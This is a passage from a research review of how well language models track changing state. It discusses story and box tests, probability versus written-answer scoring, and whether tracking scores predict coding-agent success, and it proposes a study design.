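Two large models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were nearly perfect at every level. Drożdż and Heilbron tested smaller models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to a correct and an incorrect continuation. After a story in which a watch ends up in the basket, the correct continuation begins "Later, Dora picked up the watch from the basket" and the incorrect one has her take it from the bag. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this test. Accuracy in the Pythia family rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion,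 and the model with 410 million already reached the human level.

As described earlier, replacing the objects with invented words or improbable ones hardly changed the models' accuracy. Human readers saw only the ordinary stories. These controls kept the sentence structure, which allows a shortcut. In every example that Drożdż and Heilbron print, the answer is the place named in the object's last move, so a program that looked up that sentence would get them all right. The object in the question moves at most twice, even in stories with four objects, so the harder levels add distractions more than relevant updates. At the simplest level, the wrong continuation can name a place that the story never mentions.

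### Why the boxes gave a different answer

On the boxes task, GPT-3 mostly repeated what the boxes held at the start, despite having 175 billion parameters. There are three possible reasons why a model hundreds of times smaller could match people on the stories.

The stories are probably easier because they only require finding one object, while the boxes task requires listing everything in a box. A lucky guess is also far less likely in the boxes task than when there are only two options.

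Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to continuations is also a more sensitive test than asking it for an answer. Base models did well on continuations but scored at or below chance on open questions. The instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters scored 78.0% on continuations and 55.3% on open questions about the same kind of story. Guessing accounts for part of this gap, but small models clearly assign higher probability to some correct answers that they fail to produce when asked. Probability scores need checking too, since the untrained networks that Bylinina tested scored about 42% on boxes. In the continuation test, Pythia's smallest model scored close to chance, which suggests that the continuations themselves contained few clues to the right answer.

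The time limits applied only to people, so they cannot explain the difference between the two tasks. They do affect the claim that models outperform people, because readers had to answer from memory and the models did not. Readers were wrong more than 10% of the time even with a single object in a single place, which looks like inattention rather than a failure to track. Drożdż and Heilbron set the limits to measure ordinary reading rather than puzzle-solving. Their result therefore shows that models can beat quick readers, but not that they can beat people who are allowed to reread the text or take notes.

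The easier question and the more sensitive readout probably both contribute, and the existing studies cannot show how much each matters. A better experiment would give the same models the same series of moves in both wordings, ask about both objects and boxes, and score both written answers and probabilities, making eight combinations. It would also have people answer the same questions with and without access to the text.

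### Do tracking scores predict practical work?

Most users care mainly about criterion validity, and the evidence on it is mostly indirect. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* used short functions for its comparison with real code, not the work of agents over hundreds of steps.

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) shows that a model can score high on code tests but very low on state tracking. The model, CWM, was trained on records of running programs that list the value of every variable after each line. It scored 85.0% on CRUXEval and 91.4% on HumanEval, two tests of predicting what short programs do, but 0% on programs that rearranged five variables 64 times or more.

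CWM copies out each command before it writes the next state, and most failures began when it wrote a command that was not in the program. When it was given the correct commands, its accuracy stayed at about 90% after 128 of them. Rahmani concludes that the model can track state. But according to Rahmani's description, the procedure also inserted the correct state after each command. If so, the model only ever had to make one update at a time. CWM's developers reported that training on records of commands and the resulting states improved results on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. This is some evidence that better tracking helps with practical work, but the training may have helped in ways unrelated to tracking.

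*Before They Can Solve* (2026) comes closer to testing whether benchmark results predict practical success. It used recorded runs of coding agents to build small tests for base models, for example of how well a model predicts the decisive actions in a run. Across ten models, results on these tests correlated at about 0.9 with later success on SWE-bench Verified, while ordinary short code benchmarks did not reproduce the SWE-bench ranking. With only ten models, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.6. The tests also measure general coding ability, so the correlation does not show that state tracking in particular matters. The results do suggest that questions taken from real work predict success better than short exercises.

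A tracking score might not predict success for two reasons. First, sessions also fail for reasons other than poor tracking. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that agents often find the relevant information but do not turn it into the right changes. Second, an agent can make up for poor tracking by reopening a file or writing a script. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a simple text pattern and a short program solved all 15 documents full of swaps, and processed 1,000 swaps in about a quarter of a millisecond.

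Some failures are likely to depend on state tracking more than others. *StateWise* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose notes wrongly list a project branch as unprotected, so the agent overwrites the branch's history. A useful study would count such errors separately.

1. Run at least 30 models from several families in the same agent software. Thirty is about the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. For a correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 85.
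2. Measure tracking both without written reasoning and with the reasoning and tools that the agent will have. Also measure recall and success on short coding tasks.
3. Use long tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step builds on code that the agent itself wrote. Agents seldom solve a whole task, so the number of completed steps is a better outcome than complete success.
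4. Compare what the agent assumed before each edit with the actual state of the project, and count the edits that relied on something outdated. Labelling on this scale is feasible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 agent runs with over 63,000 steps to find out how failures begin and whether agents recover.
5. Test whether adding the tracking score improves predictions for model families that the researchers left out when fitting the prediction formula. It has to improve on recall and short coding tasks, since a model that is better at everything will also do better in long sessions. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) asks a related question, namely what long tasks measure beyond matched short ones.

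Even a strong correlation would not show that poor tracking causes the failures. To test that, the researchers could give each agent a correct, up-to-date summary of the project in half of its runs, chosen at random. A memory system such as *MemTrace* is designed to supply something similar, but its records can contain mistakes, so the researchers should generate the summary directly from the files. If poor tracking limits the agents, the summary should help those with low tracking scores the most and mainly reduce the number of outdated edits. If it helps all agents equally, the tracking test probably does not measure the weakness that the summary corrects.
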